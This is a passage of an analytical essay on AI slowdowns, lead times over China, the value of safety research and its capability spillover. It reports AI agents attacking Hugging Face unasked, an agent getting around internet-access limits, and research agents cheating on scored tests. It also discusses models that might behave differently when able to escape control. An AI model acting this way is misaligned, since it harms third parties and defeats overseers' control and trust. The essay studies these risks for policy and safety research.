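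In the running example, a year of successful safety research lowers the assumed 20% chance of catastrophe to about 15.6%. Suppose, again for illustration, that the hazard doubles if a less careful developer takes the lead during that year. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 29%, so the delay would lower the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken were below about one in three. If being overtaken raised the hazard by only half, the delay would lower the risk as long as that chance were below about 64%.

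### Delaying the release instead

A company can also finish a model on schedule and hold it back for testing. Followers can't distill a model they can't use, so delaying the release slows them down without slowing the leader's own research. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back their models for an extra six months. If Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, the balance between the two may hardly change.

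Under the halfway rule, the follower would lose three months instead of six. The leader's best internal model would be 9.5 months ahead, up from 6.5, while its best public model would be only 3.5 months ahead. Someone comparing release dates would think the follower was catching up when it was falling behind.

This makes delays in release easier to justify to people who fear being overtaken, and ChinaTalk expects that Chinese companies would not capture all the lost sales. But companies that delay release still develop dangerous capabilities just as early. They can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the unreleased model can escape their control. The delay gives testers more time to find ways the public could misuse a model, but it gives researchers more time to learn to control the model only if the company also waits to use it for research.

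### When a follower doesn't need the leader

Other American companies have similar chips, data and staff, and rely much less on the leader's work than Chinese companies do. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, he says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If another American company would be two months behind without the leader's help, a leader that stopped alone would lose its lead in about two months. Anthropic's argument that others would overtake is therefore strong if one American company slows down alone, but much weaker if American companies slow down together.

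*America First* argues that if Chinese companies depend on American models for their progress, they may be racing to keep up but unable to take the lead when the leaders slow down. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies could make up for a shortage of chips with better ideas. They have found some important ways to save computing power, but companies with more chips can copy those discoveries and run more experiments.

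If China had more chips and the American advantage fell from 16 times to four times, the estimate would put a Chinese company on its own only 6.5 months behind, and an American slowdown of that length would erase the lead. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China could not make enough of its own chips to matter by 2027, because a single Dutch company makes the machines that the most advanced factories need.

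Recent Chinese models are a reason to be less confident about this. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes several from July with trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Many people outside China had not thought Chinese hardware could train models that large. The brief suggests the gap is smaller than people had believed and may be shrinking.

A follower also has to do more of its own research as it approaches the frontier, because less remains to copy. A company that has only ever followed might find this hard, but by then it may have coding models that can help. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have gained most from following the Americans, and come closest to them, in AI that writes software on its own. Such AI can do much of the work of AI research. If a follower's coding models were good enough, it could go on improving them after the leader stopped,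 at a speed that would depend mostly on its chips. The halfway rule doesn't account for this, so the estimate of 13 months could be too high if the slowdown came late.

Even if Chinese developers could overtake, they might not try. Chan says that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI across industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. They have also slowed their own companies before. In 2023, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for chatbots. The rules were mostly about political content, so this doesn't show that China would slow down to prevent a loss of control, but it does show that fear of falling behind doesn't always stop China from delaying its own companies.

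### The slowdowns of 2026

The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. The institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced that it would stop, so we can't learn from the letter whether rivals overtake one that does.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

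In 2026, two things changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

OpenAI reacted first. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI lifted that hold on 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests. Anthropic also stopped some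 of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had made a longer delay, moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had caused this, and that the company would extend the delay if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. It now requires itself to wait 14 days before using new models that advance the frontier for research on their successors, except for safety research.

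Rivals did not visibly slow down. Within five weeks of OpenAI announcing its August pause, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with Opus 5.5 coming ten days after Amodei's essay. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing stronger models after Amodei called for a slower pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one leads an independent ranking of coding agents.

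These releases are not evidence that developers tried to exploit a pause. Google had released all four models before Anthropic announced its delay, and developers begin training a model months before they release it. A company that sped up in December because of Anthropic's announcement might not release a resulting model until well into 2027. OpenAI's pauses covered only part of its work, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra days after restarting its largest run, so outsiders couldn't see how much progress it had lost.

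The delays were also too short for researchers to measure their effects. Six weeks is less than the uncertainty in every estimate of the lag, and a single release can change the lag by more than that. The companies slowed down after accidents or when they had security problems to fix, so they might have lost time anyway. To learn how rivals respond, researchers would need longer slowdowns and records of each company's internal work before and after them.

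In the running example, if every frontier developer had waited the same six weeks at the start and used them well, the assumed 20% risk would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. One company's wait would achieve less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its wait. One morning's trading is poor evidence of the long-term cost, but it counts a little against the idea that investors punish any restraint.

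### Slowing down together

In his first essay, Amodei proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic has adopted the proposal on evaluators, and six METR researchers have worked there since mid-October. The White House Accord also calls for outside auditors, so other companies have accepted something similar.

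Employees of competing companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, which is some evidence that the wish to slow down is not one company's strategy. Signing did not commit them or their employers to anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the proposals into principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit evaluators, and meet safety standards before advancing further. They would also have to wait before using a new model to build its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the wait would be 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

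Amodei admits that leading the "race to the top" also accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that a company can still influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues from this concession that Anthropic has less reason to help push the frontier forward if it can influence others from second place. How much less depends on how quickly a company loses influence as it falls behind, which neither of them measures.

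Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Under the halfway rule, they could slow down by 13 months, about twice their present lead. That would cover one year of the "year or two" he wants, but a two-year slowdown would require an agreement with China or a larger lead.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a bigger lead was always better. Some would widen the lead by speeding up American AI, but a leader that gains three months this way and then uses them to slow down is back on its original schedule. Tighter limits on chip exports would avoid this problem because they slow the follower instead.

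Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used fear of China since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Companies can benefit from this fear, so readers have reason to check their claims about the gap with China, though those claims may still be true.

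### Who gains from a slower pace?

A limit on speed can protect whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He does not think the industry should police itself. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

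If every company slows down by the same proportion, a follower needs longer to overtake the leader, which gives the leader more time to sell its best model. The leader gets this advantage even if its motives are sincere. But the objection fits some of Anthropic's actions better than others. A company that only wanted to protect its position would ask for limits on everyone and accept none alone, whereas Anthropic delayed its own model before any law required it. Both that delay and the 14-day wait are short, so they are only weak evidence of sincerity.

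Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape regulation and shut out newcomers. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. This would help a newcomer while it is small but not once it approached the frontier, because a limit on speed works there only if it binds every developer. Legislators could reduce the unfairness by basing the limit on a model's capability rather than the company's size or age.

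Competition law is a further obstacle if companies agree on a limit. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), published after Amodei's first essay, is written for companies that might join such agreements. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination will need government support. A company that decides on its own to delay a model runs much less risk of breaking the law. The law therefore makes it easier for companies to slow down separately than together, even though rivals can overtake those that slow down separately.

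Legislation could remove that obstacle, but it would give officials the power to decide when companies may proceed. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the regulators who would have this power. Two of Amodei's critics, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would not depend on regulators choosing the right speed, but other countries would also have to stop or be prevented from continuing alone.

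## How much risk does additional safety research remove?

A slower pace gives researchers time, but the time lowers risk only if they learn something useful and developers apply it. More safety research could also help if nobody slows down. A simple formula for its effect, which allows for diminishing returns, is

H = H₀ · (S/S₀)^(−b)

H₀ is the cumulative hazard with today's amount of safety work, S₀, and H is the cumulative hazard with amount S. The exponent b is roughly the percentage of the hazard that 1% more safety work removes.

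The running example assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe, so H₀ is 0.223. If b is 0.2, a value also chosen for illustration, doubling safety work multiplies the hazard by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 17.7%. A second doubling takes twice as much extra work as the first but lowers the probability by slightly less, to 15.6%. For small changes, the probability falls by (1 − P) × H × b times the percentage increase in work, so 1% more safety work lowers it by 0.8 × 0.223 × 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.036 percentage points.

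Other values of b give very different answers, starting from the same assumed 20%:

| b | Effect of 1% more safety work | Probability after doubling | Probability after a tenfold increase | Work needed to halve the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.009 points | 19.4% | 18.0% | 3.3 million times today's |
| 0.1 | −0.018 points | 18.8% | 16.2% | 1,800 times |
| 0.2 | −0.036 points | 17.7% | 13.1% | 43 times |
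| 0.5 | −0.089 points | 14.6% | 6.8% | 4.5 times |
| 1 | −0.18 points | 10.6% | 2.2% | 2.1 times |

### Why nobody knows b

Nobody can measure how much safety research reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe the way aviation regulators can measure a new safety rule's effect, by counting crashes before and after it. No such catastrophe has happened, and there is no second world with fewer safety researchers to compare with ours. Researchers can count papers or measure how often a model lies on a test, but neither shows how much less likely a catastrophe has become. Outside evaluators could estimate a model's risk before and after a particular piece of safety work, which would at least produce data, though in the form of judgments.

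Anyone modeling this risk has to assume how much of it safety research removes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a later paper by Gan, models a scenario in which raising the safety share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, without delaying any capability, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. These figures imply a b of about 0.44, at which doubling safety work would lower the 20% risk in the running example to about 15%. But Gan set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's figure for a regime in which companies must make the case that their systems are safe. The 0.44 therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's judgment and on Gan's interpretation of it as the effect of a year's pause.

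It is also uncertain whether each halving of the hazard takes more work than the last. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its compute into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, no matter how many times it had already done so. In the formula above, with b at 0.2, each halving takes 31 times as much work as all the work before it. Gan's scenario fits a field where each discovery leads to the next, while the formula fits one where people make the easy discoveries first.

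Ignorance of b does less damage to some decisions than to others. Gan imagines a regulator who must fix a company's compute shares before learning how productive safety research is. In ten of the 13 cases he tries, the regulator's choice leaves the risk within 0.28 points of the best choice on the same menu, because what each option costs customers doesn't depend on that productivity, and the ranking of the options by risk barely changes with it. (The other three cases involve safety work that also makes AI more capable.)

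For a small amount of extra work, the expected benefit depends only on the expected value of b. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that safety research achieves nothing and a 10% chance that b is 1 should expect the same benefit from 1% more work as someone who is sure that b is 0.1.

### Safety work that someone else would do

The replacement fraction applies to safety work as well as to building AI. If a donor pays for 1% more safety research, but companies would have done 80% of that extra work anyway, total research increases by only 0.2%. With b at 0.2, the assumed probability then falls by 0.007 percentage points instead of 0.036. If companies would have done only 10% of the extra work, the probability falls by 0.032 percentage points.

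Companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice. A law firm won't pay for a model that invents cases, and a business can't let an AI agent read its email if a stranger can take control of the agent by sending a message. The commercial reason to fix flattery is less certain, because some customers like it.

Other research has no obvious buyer. Few customers will pay more for a method of supervising AI on tasks that people can't check, or for a test of whether a model would seek power in a situation that almost never arises. Research that might show that a company's best model is too dangerous to release has negative commercial value, at least in the short run. A donor or researcher who wants to make a difference should therefore look first at this kind of work, if it has a reasonable chance of success. Some of it would probably get done anyway, because companies do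 some out of conviction and another donor might have paid for it.

Timing also matters. If a company would make the same discovery two years later, but dangerous systems will arrive in one year, the company's discovery will come too late to replace the earlier one.

### Findings have to reach the right developer

A safety technique reduces the risk only from developers that use it. Suppose five laboratories each cause a fifth of the hazard in the running example, and a new technique cuts the hazard from any laboratory that adopts it by a fifth. If all five adopt it, the assumed 20% risk falls to 16.3%. If only one does, it falls to 19.3%.

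Publication only partly solves this problem, because many safety measures are expensive to use. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 4% of its compute to run classifiers that check for misuse, about a fifth of the 19% it uses to serve customers.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers two sources for the compute needed to raise safety research's share from 5% to 14.8%. If it comes from customers, their share falls from 45% to 35%, and they lose the equivalent of about two months' service over 18 months. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point delays the final system by about three days, so ten points delay it by roughly a month. In a close race, a company can lose its lead through a month's delay, so it has a reason to adopt safety techniques that need little compute and put off those that need more.

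Which source of compute is better for society depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. When that share is large, taking one percentage point from it causes little delay. Gan finds that capability research is the better source once it uses more than about 64% of compute. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts, though that figure includes free users and internal use.

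### People and money

The number of AI safety researchers depends on who is counted. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, listed organisations in the field and estimated the staff of each. The total was about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. Capabilities staff are harder to count because most engineers at an AI company contribute to capabilities in some way, including those who write software for the chips or build the billing system that collects revenue to fund the next model.

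If S is measured in people, 1% more safety work is about eleven researchers. On the assumed figures, with b at 0.2 and no replacement, they would lower the 20% risk by 0.036 percentage points. This is a large effect for eleven people, and it follows from the assumption that so few people are now reducing the risk.

Compute is easier to compare. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate was based on best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. The company's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of that year. If the week was typical and research accounted for 73% of that cost, safety research used about $240 million of compute in the quarter and other research about $3.8 billion.

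Promises have far exceeded this. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it had broken the pledge. Also in 2024, a group of prominent AI researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

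### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from what people already pay to avoid dying. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

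The best level of spending in his model satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk and δ is the risk of extinction. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. The last term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, so it plays much the same role as b. With $10 million for a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. Taking δ as 1% and a deliberately low η of 0.01, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

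His full model assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1%, ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. People discount the future by about 1% a year and care nothing for future generations. On these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

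| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

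Jones then ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Even at a probability as low as the one it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid the risk. The paper puts actual safety spending at close to zero percent of world GDP.

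Neither calculation measures what safety research achieves. In most of Jones's cases η is between 0.2 and 0.3, close to the b in the running example, but those values follow from the curve he assumed. His baseline also implies spending more than $13,000 per American each year, which a field of about a thousand people could not use well for a long time. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number. His result is better evidence that a society that values lives as the United States does should spend much more than it does now, unless it has good reason to think the money would achieve nothing, than for any exact amount.

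### Is safety work worth more early or late?

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave one reason to delay such work and several reasons not to. The reason to delay is nearsightedness, meaning that a researcher who works on a distant problem may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do something mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

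Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. People who notice that a field is heading in the wrong direction save more effort the sooner they say so. Training improves a person's work for the rest of their career, and an hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord was less sure about another reason to start early, which he calls serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, like building a skyscraper floor by floor, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

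Ord concluded that people should first build up the field and its resources, and leave most of the specialist technical work for later. At the time, the median estimate among surveyed experts for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Some developers now give much earlier dates. They may be wrong, but for anyone who believes them, Ord's argument implies that it is time for the specialist work. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that nobody can know precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined portfolio of work around this uncertainty. For example, some people would work on methods that developers could use next year, while others would train researchers for the 2030s.

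Gan's model covers only the last 18 months before AI outperforms top experts. Within that period, safety research reduces risk much more if it is done early. For the same loss of service to customers, devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety leaves the risk at 57.7%, while devoting 25.8% until capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint, then returning to 5%, leaves it at 52.1%. The best schedule he found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and reduces the risk to 51%. Early work is more effective because the knowledge it produces protects against nearly all the hazard still to come, and because compute is worth less to customers while there is little of it and the models are weaker.

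This result assumes that what researchers learn from early models applies fully to later ones, which nearsightedness gives us reason to doubt. The result also weakens if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, and there is now some evidence that it might.

### When AI does the safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, making up facts and seeking power. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results with each other. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents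 knew which tests counted but never saw the questions, and they did not know that a further test existed.

For each of the ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untreated model on that hidden test. Methods chosen for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so a developer could adopt the successful ones without much loss of those abilities.

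They also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same tests. The researchers produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

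Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided. The humans could not see a result and try again, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. The human participants also may not have been the strongest in the field. The study shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than the humans. Running each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the humans were paid $150 an hour.

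A smaller experiment is closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised Opus's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Tests for all these failures existed before the agents started. Nobody can write a test for a failure that nobody has noticed, and some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, which makes each experiment on them slow. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

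*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could mislead developers even if the agents doing it were honest. Much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear right answer, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a model is safe, and people find many of these tasks hard to check. Agents could make the same mistake throughout the work without them or their supervisors noticing, and the developer could then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. If the research had visibly failed, the developer would at least have had a reason to stop.

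Whether automated research makes today's human work less valuable depends on whether it replaces that work or builds on it. Suppose, in the running example with b at 0.2, that AI systems increase total safety work a hundredfold before the dangerous period begins. The assumed probability falls to 8.5%. Human work equal to 1% of today's total, of a kind the AI systems could have done themselves, then removes only about 0.00016 percentage points, less than a two-hundredth of what it would remove without them. But if the same people make all the automated research 1% more effective, for example by writing better tests or finding ways to catch its mistakes, they remove 0.016 percentage points, a hundred times as much. If the AI systems arrive too late to help, both kinds of work keep their original value.

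### Does today's research apply to the most dangerous systems?

Pessimists think most current safety research addresses problems that would not cause the catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that researchers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that the methods must work on the first try on AI that could take over. A model that behaves well when it has no chance of escaping human control may behave differently when it has one. On this view, better scores on today's tests are weak evidence of safety and may do harm by making developers confident.

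To express this in the formula, suppose that present research affects only a fifth of the hazard in the running example. With b at 0.2, doubling the research would lower the assumed 20% probability only to 19.5%, and no amount of research would bring it below 16.3%. Jones similarly assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk.

One reply is that the systems people study are becoming more like the ones they fear. Amodei argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023. Instead of aligning a superintelligence directly, developers could also use each generation of AI to help align the next, as Sonnet 5 did on a small scale, so that each method has to work only across one step. Someone would still have to notice if an error entered at one step and passed to all the later ones, which is the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe.

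The pessimists' argument also bears more on what safety researchers should work on than on how many there should be. If most of the risk comes from problems that few people work on, the first serious efforts on those problems could be worth far more than another improvement to a familiar test, and companies are unlikely to make those efforts on their own. A thorough pessimist will answer that b is close to zero for these problems too, because nobody can learn by trial and error how to prevent a disaster that allows only one attempt. On that view, safety research is mainly useful for producing evidence that persuades developers and governments to stop.

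## Does safety research also speed AI up?

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable or more profitable, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner. The calculations so far leave out this effect, called *capability spillover*, because they assume that safety work changes only the hazard. A model that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for larger training runs. Research on how models work can also lead to better ways to build them.

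Safety researchers bring their skills to the companies that hire them and make those companies look responsible. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a forum post, adds that a company may save money when a talented researcher takes a safety job out of conviction, because a replacement would have wanted a higher salary, and that the company will probably spend the savings on racing. The post argues that this effect is small because safety budgets are small. Safety research may speed AI up more by reassuring people. If it makes a system look safe, a company may release that system sooner, and governments may worry less about the next one.

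### Training on human feedback

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly. This helps turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that does what users ask.

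Paul Christiano began working on the method at OpenAI in 2017 as a step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. At the time, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder problems until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, also use many of the same components.

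Christiano considered the objection that RLHF hastens dangerous AI by making models more useful. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that as RLHF became more important, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it anyway. He thought that keeping AI unhelpful would only hide its abilities for a while, and that progress would be more abrupt once people noticed them.

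In a footnote he added much later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. This would put him among the hundred people who accelerated AI most, but not the top ten. He did not think it would do major harm if ChatGPT drew the world's attention to AI a week earlier, because few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018, and earlier attention might even have helped.

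This discount depends on which week the world loses. If ChatGPT starts a five-year rush of both AI development and safety research, releasing it a week earlier shortens the quiet period before the rush by a week but doesn't shorten the rush itself. But if its success also attracts money that shortens the rush, safety researchers lose some of the weeks in which they would have learned the most.

A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, largely because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable, but after the critic explained that total investment in AI might be $200–500 billion in 2023, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT could have raised it by 2–5%. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed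 powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and that there was a small chance the race had made a huge difference.

In the running example, which assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe, a well-used month at the start lowers that chance by about 0.46 percentage points. If lost time raised it at the same rate, Christiano's range would add 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the critic's would add 0.8 to 1.7. Both ranges are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole.

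Much of the disagreement is about what companies would have used instead of RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF improved OpenAI's earlier models only modestly, and he thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for anyone to use. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. One guess is that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that is right, the alternative produced a nearly unsellable chatbot, and RLHF mattered more than Christiano thought.

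Another commenter argued that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding AI up if not. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently has effects even if others would eventually do it, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. His answer is sound, but someone who discounts the harm of RLHF because others would have developed it must also discount the benefit, unless others would have done less of the safety work than of the commercial work.

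Christiano also thought the best argument that he had done harm was that researchers worried about safety had helped train language models at all, rather than anything about the method itself.

This debate took place in 2023, and later writers have mostly restated the positions instead of measuring the effect. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred call RLHF and similar techniques arguably crucial to AI's commercial success, but they cite Christiano's post for an overview of the argument. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, companies fund safety work until an extra dollar spent on it earns them no more than an extra dollar spent on capabilities. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, companies have had stronger commercial reasons to stop their models from taking harmful actions, so they would now do much of this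 research anyway. A similar project today would therefore probably speed AI up less than RLHF did, but it would also have less benefit.

### Should researchers publish what they find inside models?

Insights from interpretability research could speed AI up. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Later that year, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used small tests of this ability to find out why an alternative to the transformer performed worse. They redesigned the alternative to pass the tests, and a small hybrid of the two designs predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer. Later designs built on theirs, though the transformer remained the standard.

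Findings about how a model works can therefore help people design a better one. But Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness another way, so this example doesn't show that interpretability has brought powerful AI measurably closer.

In April 2023, Nate Soares, who supports interpretability research, argued that researchers should keep it private if they begin to understand AI well enough to advance the frontier. The same month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case what to publish. Researchers would publish work with little potential to improve capabilities and at first share the rest with only a few trusted people and organisations.

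Secrecy also hinders safety work, because independent researchers can't check or extend findings they haven't seen, and other developers can't use them to make their own models safer. It is least effective inside a frontier company, where spillover would be fastest, because the colleagues who train its models may learn about the findings first. Withholding a result is most useful when the result would clearly help someone train a stronger model but would help safety researchers only a little.

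### Telling safety progress from capability progress

A company that reports better safety scores may have done safety research, or it may just have trained a larger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often safety benchmarks fail to distinguish the two. They ran language models on a set of capability tests and used principal component analysis to combine the results into the single score that best captured the differences between models. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

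| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench: giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

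Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark's correlation with capability could depend heavily on the scoring method. Two measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20. The first was higher because it also rewards correct answers.

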